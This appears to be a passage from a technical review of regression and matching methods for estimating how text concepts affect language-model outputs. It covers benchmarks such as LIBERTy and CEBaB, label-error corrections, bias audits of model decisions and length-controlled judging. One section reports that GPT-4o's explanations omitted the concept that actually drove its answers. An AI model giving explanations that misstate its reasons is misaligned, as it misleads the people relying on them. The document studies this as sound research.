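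Gat and colleagues found that averaging over several matches also helped in a second dataset, where GPT-4 rewrote tweets to suggest a different age, gender or job for the writer. Matches had to come from tweets on other subjects, so they were never exact. Using ten matches instead of one reduced the L2 error of label matching from 0.54 to 0.43 for one classifier and from 0.73 to 0.65 for another.

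### LIBERTy's simulated causes

Toker and colleagues use total effects as the reference in LIBERTy, whereas CEBaB's edits come closer to direct effects. LIBERTy's three datasets contain interviews with nurses, in which the model predicts workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, in which it predicts a disease, and personal statements by job applicants, in which it predicts their quality. Each has a causal graph with at least eight variables, including the predicted label, and an equation for every concept. In the hiring data, for example, work experience depends on age, education and random noise:

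```
experience = round(0.5 × age group + 0.3 × education + noise), limited to 0, 1 or 2
```

GPT-4o writes each text from the resulting values, a persona and a template, with random sampling turned off. For the counterfactual text, Toker and colleagues keep the same noise terms, persona and template.

Each dataset has 1,500 texts for training the explained model and 500 for fitting explanation methods. The test sets contain 932 to 1,317 pairs. The texts average more than 300 words, much longer than CEBaB's reviews. Toker and colleagues trained three of the five explained models on the task (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5) and only prompted the other two (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o).

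They report the mean of the L2, cosine and norm-difference errors. They also report how often a method ranks two concept changes correctly for the same text, counted class by class. Averaged over datasets and models, the results were:

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
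| Exact matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on an encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the network's representation (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Each matching method averages over three matches. With 500 texts, perfect matches are often unavailable, in which case "exact" matching accepts one mismatched label.

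The results for two of these methods differ between the benchmarks. On CEBaB, edits by a language model did much better than matching, but on LIBERTy they did worse. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models edit the way people do, which helps when human edits are the reference but not when a change should affect other concepts too. The encoder trained to predict the label was the best method on LIBERTy, but a similar one did badly in the CEBaB experiments of Gat and colleagues. Its cosine error for BERT with one match was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for random matches.

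The CEBaB result is expected, because such an encoder places texts with similar predicted labels close together. It therefore tends to find a match with the same output as the original and to estimate an effect near zero. Toker and colleagues attribute its success on LIBERTy to representations suited to the task, but that doesn't explain why similar representations failed on CEBaB. So the 0.34 may not carry over to other data, and exact concept matching, at 0.45, is the more useful standard for a regression on labels.

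Comparing rankings of whole concepts by average importance is closer to a test of average effects. In this comparison, exact concept matching ordered 77% of concept pairs correctly, and the encoder trained on the label ordered 85%.

### What LIBERTy would require of a regression

Toker and colleagues chose methods that had done well on CEBaB and had convenient code. They did not test an S-learner, T-learner or doubly robust estimator, but their published equations show what difficulties each would face.

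The 500 texts are too few to fit a saturated model, because the concepts have 2,187 possible combinations in the disease data and 3,456 in each of the other two datasets. An additive S-learner needs just 15 to 17 parameters per output, which leaves about 30 texts per parameter. A T-learner for the effect of race, which has four values, would fit four models with about 125 texts each.

The usual S-learner would also estimate the wrong effect for many concepts. In the hiring data, changing an applicant's gender from female to male adds 0.4 to their education score before rounding, which raises the education level of somewhat less than 40% of applicants. The reference effect of gender includes this change and its consequences, but a regression on all the labels holds education fixed and therefore leaves them out.

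The analyst therefore needs a separate set of covariates for each concept, and can no longer use one regression for all of them. For average effects, this makes the problem of sparse cells much smaller:

- **Gender in the hiring data** has no causes in the simulation, so it has no confounders. The raw difference in mean outputs is already an unbiased estimate of its average total effect.
- **Education** depends on gender, race and age. Adjusting for these three gives 24 covariate settings and 96 cells, with about five texts per cell on average.
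- **Light sensitivity in the disease data** shares a cause with the other symptoms, namely the disease. If the analyst knows the true disease, adjusting for it is enough, and there are only nine cells.

Individual effects are harder to estimate because the mediators contain information about the person. For example, an applicant in the middle age group with only a high-school education and the lowest level of work experience must have negative noise in the equation above. A doctorate would add 0.9, which could raise this applicant's experience to the middle level but not to the highest. An applicant of the same age and education who already has the middle level could reach the highest. A regression that leaves out work experience gives both applicants the same estimate, and one that holds it fixed misses the change in experience. To do better, the analyst would have to model how each mediator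 responds and then pass the changed labels to the outcome model.

For some changes, the data also have almost no overlap. About 125 of the 500 texts in the nursing data describe nurses aged 24 to 32. Under the simulation's equation, at most two or three of them would have 20 to 25 years of experience, which no real nurse that young could have. An additive regression would still estimate the model's predictions for such nurses, using the effect of long experience among older ones.

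LIBERTy could also provide an unusually clean test of doubly robust estimators. Toker and colleagues published the equations, so an analyst can calculate the true propensities instead of estimating them. Running the estimator with the true propensities and then with fitted ones would show how much of its error comes from the propensity model and how much from the outcome model.

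## Missing and wrong concept labels

The S-learner in CEBaB had labels for all four concepts. Most analysts have less complete or less reliable labels. They may have none for a concept that matters, or they may rely on a language model whose labels are sometimes wrong.

### A concept that nobody labelled

Suppose nobody labelled service in the running example of 1,000 reviews. The additive regression then contains only the food label, and its coefficient is the raw difference of 0.79. With service included, the coefficient was 0.63. The omitted-variable formula, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* also lists as Cochran's formula, connects the two:

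```
b_short = b_long + δ × s
0.794   = 0.628  + 0.624 × 0.266
```

Here s is the service coefficient in the full regression, and δ is the coefficient from regressing the service label on the food label. In this example, δ is the difference in the rate of good service between good-food and bad-food reviews, which is 62 percentage points. If the regression also includes other covariates, δ is the difference that remains after adjusting for them. A hidden concept causes no bias if it does not affect the output, or if it is unrelated to food once the other labelled concepts are held fixed. Otherwise, collecting more reviews does not reduce the bias.

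The formula compares two additive regressions, so it explains only the gap between 0.79 and 0.63. The true average effect is 0.50. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, derive a version that doesn't assume a linear model. They study medical systems that learn from full patient records but later see only a patient's own description. If m(c, Z) is the mean output at food value c and service Z, the bias with service hidden is

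```
  (E[m(good, Z) | good food] − E[m(good, Z)])
− (E[m(bad, Z)  | bad food]  − E[m(bad, Z)])

= (0.929 − 0.675) − (0.134 − 0.175) = 0.29
```

Most of the bias is in the first bracket, the mean score with good food.

### Pseudo-concepts from the model's representation

A hidden concept still leaves traces in the text, and Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to use them. Their method works as follows:

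1. Take the explained model's last hidden state for each text and reduce it to a small number of columns, H.
2. Regress each column of H on the observed concept labels and keep the residuals. These residuals are the pseudo-concepts, and they are uncorrelated with every observed label.
3. Fit a linear regression of the explained model's output on the labels and the pseudo-concepts together.
4. To estimate an effect, change the concept label, predict the output, and subtract the model's actual output for the original text.

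Gao and Chen tested this on CEBaB by withholding the labels of one or two of the four concepts and averaging over all the possible choices. With three concepts observed, nine or twelve pseudo-concepts worked best. The L2 errors were:

| Explained model | Concepts hidden | Matching | S-learner | Causal proxy model | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | One | 1.52 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Two | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
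| RoBERTa | One | 1.48 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | Two | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | One | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | Two | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE has a lower error than the S-learner in every row and about the same error as the causal proxy model, which Gao and Chen trained on human-edited texts. The scores are not comparable with those that Abraham and colleagues reported for CEBaB. Two lists of probabilities can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, so a mean matching error of 1.52 is impossible on the probability scale. The errors are probably on the scale of the classifier's logits, the unbounded class scores from which it computes probabilities, because Gao and Chen set up their linear model for logits.

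Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from hidden concepts. This conflicts with the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves for any set of regressors. The pseudo-concepts are orthogonal to the observed labels, so adding them does not change those labels' coefficients. In the running example, the food coefficient stays at 0.79 even if H contains a perfect record of the service. A penalty or training on small batches could shift the coefficients slightly, but nothing in the design would make them more accurate. The projection in step 2 removes the overlap between food and service that an adjustment would need.

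The gain more likely comes from residual variation. Gao and Chen's S-learner differs from the one in CEBaB in that it subtracts the actual output from a prediction, as MCCE does. Write a for the intercept, b for the food coefficient, and q for what the pseudo-concepts contribute to a bad-food review. A classifier's output is usually a simple function of its last hidden state, so suppose the regression with pseudo-concepts reproduces every output. Then f(x) = a + q, and the two estimates are

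```
S-learner:  (a + b) − f(x)      = b − q
MCCE:       (a + b + q) − f(x)  = b
```

The S-learner predicts the same score after the edit for every review, whatever else the review contains. MCCE carries the rest of the text over to the edited review, which helps if the edit doesn't change that text's contribution to the score. Editing what a review says about food usually doesn't change the contribution of a hidden concept such as service.

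The running example shows that MCCE can lower the error without changing the bias. In this version, each review has the mean score of its cell, the service labels are hidden, and the task is to predict how the scores of the 740 bad-food reviews would change if the food were good. The S-learner predicts a score of 0.93 for all of them. MCCE predicts 0.84 under bad service and 1.09 under good service, where the true values are 0.40 and 0.95. The root-mean-square error is 0.43 for the S-learner and 0.37 for MCCE, but both methods estimate the average effect among these reviews as 0.79, when the true effect is 0.45.

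In this limiting case, MCCE gives the same answer as a linear S-learner that predicts both outputs without pseudo-concepts. Gao and Chen don't report this baseline or any scores with all four concepts observed. A similar advantage for MCCE with all four observed would point to residual variation.

Their printed formula for new texts can also be read to mean that the analyst recomputes the pseudo-concepts after changing the label. The effect is then the food coefficient from an ordinary regression on the labels and H. This regression would adjust for service, but H also contains information about food and nearly determines the output, so the estimated food effect would shrink towards zero.

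### How strong would a hidden concept have to be?

An analyst who can't remove the bias can at least limit its size with a sensitivity analysis. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a software tutorial, rewrite the omitted-variable formula in terms of two shares of variance:

```
|bias| = √( R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D) ) × standard error × √(degrees of freedom)
```

R²_D is the share of the concept label's remaining variance that the hidden concept explains after adjusting for the labelled covariates. R²_Y is the corresponding share for the output, after adjusting for the covariates and the concept itself. If scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 0.15, hidden service has R²_D = 0.30 and R²_Y = 0.35, which gives the bias of 0.17 found above. The robustness value is the share of both remaining variances that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero.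 Here it is 81%, so the sign of the food effect is safe, although its size is badly wrong. To judge which shares are plausible, the analyst can compare the hidden concept's likely strength with that of a labelled one. Using the labelled concept's own shares can understate the bias considerably, so Cinelli and colleagues derive a proper bound. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends the approach to machine-learning outcome models, and *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* applies it to text. The latter compares two weight-loss drugs using Reddit posts. Leaving out relevant word categories, or masking drug names and body weights, never moved the lower bound on the point estimate below zero, although the ordinary confidence interval always included zero.

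### Wrong labels for the concept under study

Now suppose service has labels again, but a careless annotator gets 10% of the labels wrong at random, turning good into bad and bad into good. The expected estimates of the food effect depend on which labels contain the errors:

| Labels with 10% errors | Saturated model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Food | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Service | 0.72 | 0.70 |
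| Both | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Errors in the food label weaken the estimated food effect, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls attenuation bias. The estimate falls by more than 40% even though the label is 90% accurate, and most of the loss comes from the bad-service row. In that row, 49 of the 490 bad-food reviews and nine of the ten good-food reviews are labeled "good". The label is therefore wrong for 49 of these 58 reviews, and the estimated effect in this row falls from 0.35 to 0.05. Under good service, where the two food values are equally common, it falls only from 0.65 to 0.52.

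Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, prove the general result for a property with two values:

```
estimated effect at z = (1 − ε₀ − ε₁) × true effect at z
```

ε₀ is the share of wrong labels among texts labelled as having the property, and ε₁ is the share among the other texts. Both are shares of the labels handed out, so a rare value suffers most even when every text is equally likely to be mislabelled. The result requires that errors be unrelated to the output once the true property and the confounders are known. If the labels are also better than chance and the true effect has the same sign everywhere, the estimate can shrink but not change sign. In simulations with Amazon reviews, Pryzant and colleagues found that it became hard for any method to recover the effect once fewer than 80% of the labels were correct.

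The bias from wrong labels is less predictable when a concept has three values. Suppose the mean scores are 0.1 for negative food, 0.3 for unknown and 0.9 for positive. If 10% of the reviews labelled "unknown" are really positive, the mean for that label rises to 0.36, and the estimated effect of changing food from negative to unknown is 0.26 instead of 0.20.

### Wrong labels for a covariate

When the errors are in the service labels, the estimate moves in the opposite direction, from 0.50 to 0.72. The regression now compares reviews with the same service *label*, but their actual service still differs. Of the 34 reviews labelled as good food with bad service, 25 actually have good service, which raises the mean of that group from 0.40 to 0.80. Adjusting for these labels removes only about a quarter of the excess in the raw difference of 0.79. As with a missing label, a doubly robust estimator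 doesn't help. With errors in both concepts' labels, the saturated model gives 0.42, which is closer to the truth only because the two biases partly cancel.

Confounding left in the estimate can reverse its sign. Pryzant and colleagues simulated a case in which a positive review lowered the chance of a click by 15 percentage points. When they labeled reviews using a list of positive words and adjusted only for product type, they estimated an increase of 6 points. After they also adjusted for the text, the estimate was 0.5, so the adjustment removed the false increase but didn't recover the true decrease.

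### When the errors are not random

The annotator and the explained model can misread a text in the same way. Suppose 25 of the 250 reviews with bad food and good service praise the food sarcastically. The classifier scores them 0.95, as if the praise were sincere, and the annotator labels their food as good. The scores of the other 225 average 0.23, so the errors in the food label inflate the estimated food effect under good service from 0.65 to 0.72. This is a particular risk when a language model supplies the labels used to explain a similar language model.

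*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) reanalysed 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials, using logistic regression to predict whether a complaint was passed on to superiors from whether it accused the prefecture's officials of wrongdoing. The coefficient was −1.04 with expert labels, but it ranged from −0.39 to −1.87 with labels from three language models of similar accuracy, so label errors weakened the association in some cases and exaggerated it in others. Nominal 95% intervals based on the language models' labels contained the expert-based coefficient in only 15% to 57% of resamples.

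*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem on a larger scale, using 13 million labels from 18 language models on 37 annotation tasks to test 2,361 hypotheses. Judged against the results from human labels, labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about statistical significance for 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But label accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, compared with 21% for task characteristics.

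A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) illustrates that an annotator's accuracy is a poor guide to the bias in an estimated effect. With labels from an annotator who made random errors, the estimate of a true effect of 1.0 fell to 0.62. Two more accurate annotators who made systematic errors produced worse estimates. The labels in that simulation were the outcome of the regression. But an explained model's output needs no annotator, so here only the concept labels can introduce this kind of error.

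### Correcting the regression with expert labels

An analyst can keep the cheap labels and have experts check a random sample. Design-based supervised learning combines the two in the same way that AIPW combines predictions with weighted residuals. A least-squares fit chooses coefficients so that each predictor multiplied by the residual sums to zero over all texts. Let ψ stand for one text's contribution to that sum. Egami and Shin give the corrected contribution as

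```
ψ(predicted label) + (R / ρ) × { ψ(expert label) − ψ(predicted label) }
```

R is 1 if an expert checked the text and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the probability of being checked. The predicted label comes from a model trained on the checked texts to correct the cheap labels. The analyst chooses ρ and so knows it, whereas AIPW has to estimate its propensities. The correction is valid in large samples however bad the cheap labels are, as long as the experts are right. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method for outcomes only. Egami and Shin's version also covers predictors, which is necessary for concept effects. With 500 expert labels for the Chinese complaints, the method gave an estimate of −1.28, and its intervals contained the expert-based value in 98% of resamples.

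Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea. A later version adds an adjustable weight on the predicted labels, which can be set to zero if they are uninformative.

The probability ρ may differ between texts, which is useful for rare cells. In the example with 10% errors in the food label, the 58 reviews labelled as good food with bad service distort the estimate most. If experts check only those 58, the effect in that row returns to 0.35 and the average rises from 0.29 to 0.43. To correct the rest, the analyst also has to give each of the remaining reviews some chance of being checked.

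These corrections remove bias but make estimates less precise. Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. A concept with a weak effect, such as noise, could therefore easily seem irrelevant. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reports that both methods can do better than using the expert labels alone, but on one dataset design-based supervised learning did worse than the expert labels at every sample size. One possible reason is that weighting often makes estimates unstable.

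Some methods need no expert labels but make assumptions about the errors. Egami and Shin combine three or more annotators whose mistakes must be independent given the true label and the measured features of the text. For the Chinese complaints, this gave an estimate of −0.84, with intervals that contained the expert-based value in 86% of resamples. Language models that all misread sarcasm would violate the assumption unless the measured features capture sarcasm. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) instead either subtract an estimate of the bias or fit the labels and the regression jointly (*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*). *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that keeping a language model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can change how precise the corrected regression is.

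## Experiments that assign or edit concepts before fitting the regression

The regressions so far used whatever combinations of concepts appeared in existing texts. An investigator who can write or edit texts can choose the combinations. If the investigator randomly chooses which reviews praise the food, that praise is unrelated to the service, the writer's mood and unlabelled concepts such as the room, so there is no confounding to remove. The investigator also knows the propensities and can include as many texts with a rare combination as with a common one. Regression is still useful because it removes variation caused by the other concepts and pools information across effects that are hard to measure individually.

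### 250 reviews in every cell

Suppose writers produce 250 reviews for each cell of the running example, and the cell means stay the same. An additive model fitted to these 1,000 reviews predicts:

| | Bad food: mean / fitted | Good food: mean / fitted | Food effect: true / fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service | 0.05 / −0.025 | 0.40 / 0.475 | 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Good service | 0.30 / 0.375 | 0.95 / 0.875 | 0.65 / 0.50 |

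The food coefficient is now 0.50, the true average effect, instead of 0.63. The propensity of good food is 0.5 in both rows, so the variance weights p(1 − p) are equal. The model still has the wrong form. It gives every review the same effect, which is off by 0.15 in each row, and one of its predicted scores is negative.

Balance also improves precision. With a standard deviation of 0.15 within cells, the standard error of the saturated estimate falls from 0.025 to about 0.01, because no small group of reviews has to represent hundreds of others. If coin flips rather than exact quotas had set the food and service values, the raw difference in means would also be unbiased, with a standard error of 0.017. Adding service to the regression would reduce the standard error to 0.011.

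Political scientists and market researchers call this design a conjoint experiment. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes respondents choosing between profiles, such as job applicants, whose attributes the researcher draws at random from a distribution fixed in advance. The usual target is the average marginal component effect, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines as the effect of one attribute value against another, averaged over the distribution of the other attributes. The average therefore depends on which distribution the researcher chooses. If 80% of real reviews reported good service, the average effect of food in those reviews would be 0.59, but the additive model fitted to the balanced texts would still give 0.50. A saturated model can correct this by reweighting its two row effects.

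A balanced design protects estimates of average effects, but it doesn't show whether those effects vary. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) used a balanced design to study how four language models simulate mental health patients with different demographic features. When the regression allowed the language models to differ only in their average level, the overall F statistic fell from 4.24 to 0.60, and the conclusion changed from interaction to additive effects.

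### Factorial audits of model decisions

The best-known early audit of this kind is *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, by Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023). They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decision questions, such as whether to approve a loan, and filled in each one with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, for a total of 9,450 prompts. They then regressed the log-odds of "yes" on age, gender and race. They let the intercept and each demographic effect vary between questions.

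Because every combination occurred once per question, simple differences in mean log-odds gave nearly the same estimates as the regression. Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and non-white people than for a white man of 60, and less likely for older people. The effects of race and gender were smaller when only a name indicated the person's race and gender. These effects are in log-odds, so they aren't average concept effects on the probability of a "yes".

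Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, applied a similar design to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They combined 12 applications with 40 names in each of three domains (hiring, lending and medical triage) and asked the models for a rating, a decision or a ranking of four candidates. Their mixed-effects regressions included a separate intercept for each application and each name. None of the 36 planned demographic contrasts remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names on a five-point scale (interval 0.002 to 0.092).

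A null result is informative only if the audit could have detected an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They estimated 0.48 for an added disparity of 0.50 and 0.19 for one of 0.25, but the intervals for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 included zero. The audit could have missed a small bias in rankings, particularly in lending and triage, where they collected less data. The results also don't show that models have become fairer since 2023, because the two audits used different questions and Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race and gender only through names.

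Assigning concepts removes confounding only if the assignment is unrelated to the rest of the text, and the same audit shows how this can fail. To test other wordings of the instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran used a smaller set of prompts, and their schedule accidentally tied particular names to particular applications. The applications with Black names had an average baseline rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. Under one wording, Black names appeared to lower the rating by 0.32. Comparing the same applications under both wordings in the regression gave a difference of −0.01, and a new run with equal quotas gave +0.01.

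Two other audits use the conjoint design directly. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the model picks one of five hotels, each with seven randomly assigned attributes. The investigators generated all the choice sets in advance and published a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that nobody could change the design after seeing the answers. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) regresses a choice indicator on each doctor's attributes and list position. Only one doctor in each set can be chosen, so the outcomes within a set depend on one another, and the standard errors must be clustered by set.

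### Editing questions and pooling the effects

Researchers can also edit one concept at a time in existing texts. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this in *Walk the Talk?* to test whether language models' explanations mention the concepts that influenced their answers. They used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question and then edit the question by removing a concept or replacing its value. They tested three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had each one answer every original and edited question 50 times.

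Thirty questions came from each of two datasets. The first was a version of BBQ, a test of social bias, in which each question follows an ambiguous story about two people and asks, for example, which of them is incompetent. The second was MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. With the edits, each model gave 14,900 responses for BBQ and 17,200 for MedQA.

For each edit e of a question x, the regression compares the log-odds of each answer y with those of a reference answer y₀:

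```
log( P(y) / P(y₀) ) = α_xy + β_ey × I_e
β_ey ~ Normal(0, σ_K)
```

The indicator I_e is 1 for responses to the edited question and 0 for responses to the original. Each question has its own intercept α, so it serves as its own control and the regression needs no other covariates. Each edit has its own coefficients β, but the regression pools information across edits in the same category K, such as identity, behaviour or context. These edits share σ_K, the typical size of effects in the category. The regression estimates σ_K from the data, with a uniform prior between 0 and 100. If context edits rarely change answers, σ_K is small for that category, and the regression shrinks an apparently large effect of one context edit strongly towards zero.

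Partial pooling usually pulls effects towards a common mean, but Matton and colleagues fix that mean at zero. Swapping two people's genders may favour the first person in one question and the second in another, so only the size of the effects is likely to be similar across questions.

They then use the fitted probabilities to compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after each edit, and average it over the edits of each concept. This measures how far the distribution of answers moves, but not in which direction, so it isn't comparable with the average concept effect. The regression helps because the divergence is unreliable when computed from raw frequencies. If an edit has no effect and all three answers are reasonably common, the divergence between two samples of 50 responses is still about 0.04 on average, and many of the effects that Matton and colleagues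 report are no larger than that. If an answer occurs after the edit but never before it, the divergence is infinite.

The final score, called faithfulness, is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations mention them. A second hierarchical regression estimates it, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Explained model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
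| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence. The effects for single questions are more informative. One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. The men's wealth had the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers, 0.64, compared with 0.03 for what they were doing. Yet GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing and never their wealth. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" when the question included their wealth, but often chose the man asking for help when it was removed.

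### Filling sparse cells with chains of edits

Matton and colleagues estimate effects around individual questions. Edits can also fill gaps in a whole dataset, as in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, which uses them to prepare the data for learning a causal graph. The explained model first proposes concepts and labels every text with them. The procedure then works as follows:

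1. Take a text and one of its concepts, and draw a class at random, such as migraine.
2. Ask the model to rewrite the text so that the concept supports that class, or no longer supports it if it did before.
3. Label the new text. Keep it if the intended concept has changed and at most one or two others have changed with it. Otherwise try again, up to five times.
4. Continue with the other concepts, for 11 rounds in total.

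A causal discovery algorithm then infers a graph from the enlarged data. The explained models were Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. The tasks involved LIBERTy's disease data, film reviews and choosing between two answers to a Reddit question.

There is no true graph to compare against, so the evaluation relies on indirect measures. The concepts with an arrow to the model's prediction predicted it 2 to 8 percentage points more accurately than other sets of concepts did on average. Further rounds eventually stopped changing the graph for Gemini and Qwen, but small differences remained for gpt-oss. Regressions trained on the enlarged data also did better on held-out texts than those trained on original texts alone. However, the same procedure had enlarged the test data, which favours regressions trained on the enlarged data.

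None of these measures shows whether the added texts improve estimates of concept effects. The labels are also unsuitable for estimating those effects. They record which classes a concept supports according to the model, so regressing the model's predictions on them is partly circular. LIBERTy's disease data have ordinary labels and reference effects, so an investigator could fit a regression with and without the added texts and compare the errors.

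In the running example, suppose we add 240 edited reviews to the ten with good food and bad service. If the edits are perfect, the standard error of the average food effect falls from 0.025 to about 0.009. But if editing also raises each score by 0.05, say because the edited reviews are more polite, the estimated effect is too high by 0.024, and the total error is about the same as without the edits. The edited reviews therefore reduce the total error here only if the side effects of editing change the score by less than about 0.05.

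### Judging answers at equal length

Regression can also adjust the verdicts of a language model that acts as a judge. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their outcome model is a logistic regression:

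```
log-odds(judge prefers m) = (θ_m − θ_b)
                          + φ_m × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation)
                          + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x
```

The first term compares the evaluated model m with the baseline b. The second is the effect of length, which levels off when the length difference is large. In the third, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ describes how strongly each model's chance of winning depends on it. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, predict the judge's preference for every instruction and average the predictions. This is g-computation with length as a mediator, so the result is a direct effect of switching from the baseline to the evaluated model.

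A weak penalty on φ protects against cheating. Without it, a developer could truncate the answers that a model does badly on, and the regression would attribute those losses to short length and remove them from the score. The penalty makes the regression attribute losses to the model first.

Dubois and colleagues tested the regression by changing answer length on purpose, asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, in addition to using the standard prompt. In ordinary leaderboard data, length is not assigned and varies with the model. Across the three prompts, the baseline model's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the models they tested, length control reduced the relative spread between prompts from 25% to 10%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot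 Arena, where people vote on the answers of anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

The regression can lack overlap. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that it needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. One model in the paper wrote answers that averaged 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it was trained from. The paper suggests prompting such models for answers of the missing lengths, which amounts to assigning the concept.

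*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares the regression with a form of matching, in which the judge sees a reference answer of similar length. The figures are win rates in percent for three styles of GPT-4 answer:

| Style of answer | Regression | Judge, matched length | People, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
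| Written for quality | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

The matched comparisons are within about one point of the human ones, while the regression is off by up to ten points. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the regression predicts preferences at the baseline's length rather than that of the evaluated answer. Still, the low figure for answers written for quality suggests that the regression counts some real quality as an effect of length.

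According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, AlpacaEval's official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024 and includes none of the frontier models released in 2026. The method has lasted longer. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, added answer length and formatting features such as headers and lists to the regression it uses to rank models from human votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

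### When an edit changes more than the concept

The main objection to edited texts is that a language model asked to make a review more positive about the food may also make it longer, milder or better written. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the assigned edit causes these changes, and the regression includes their effects in its estimate for food.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's edits for each dataset by hand and reported error rates of 6% for BBQ and 10% for MedQA. Some edits changed a concept in one place but not in another. Others changed a second concept too, such as an edit to a question about two people that was meant to change race but also changed gender. Some concepts can't be separated, such as a patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit when the symptoms are the reason. The checks covered coherence and the listed concepts,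 so they could miss a change in tone.

An edit can also change too little. In one question, GPT-4o deleted the statement that a patient was anorexic but left the statements that she refused meals and thought she was fat. The measured effect of the eating disorder was at most 0.04 for all three models, perhaps because they could still infer the disorder. Replacing a value is less prone to this problem than removing it, because the new text states a different value. Matton and colleagues also suggest editing correlated concepts together, which would give their joint effect.

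Analysts can check the edits by labelling every edited text again, as the counterfactual chains do. If an edit has changed another labelled concept, the regression can adjust for it. But in the chains the same model edits the texts, labels them and supplies the predictions, so its weaknesses can affect all three. Keeping failed edits under their intended label weakens the estimated effect, as any wrong label does. Dropping them avoids this, but the remaining reviews may be unrepresentative because some reviews are harder to edit than others.

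The design can cancel some side effects. If the same language model writes the reviews in all four cells and its excess politeness shifts every score by the same amount, the shift disappears when we subtract one cell mean from another. It remains if only the rare cell contains generated texts. Side effects that depend on the target value, such as extra politeness only when the food is good, remain in either case. Analysts can look for them by having people compare the edited texts on length, tone and other properties that the edit should not have changed.

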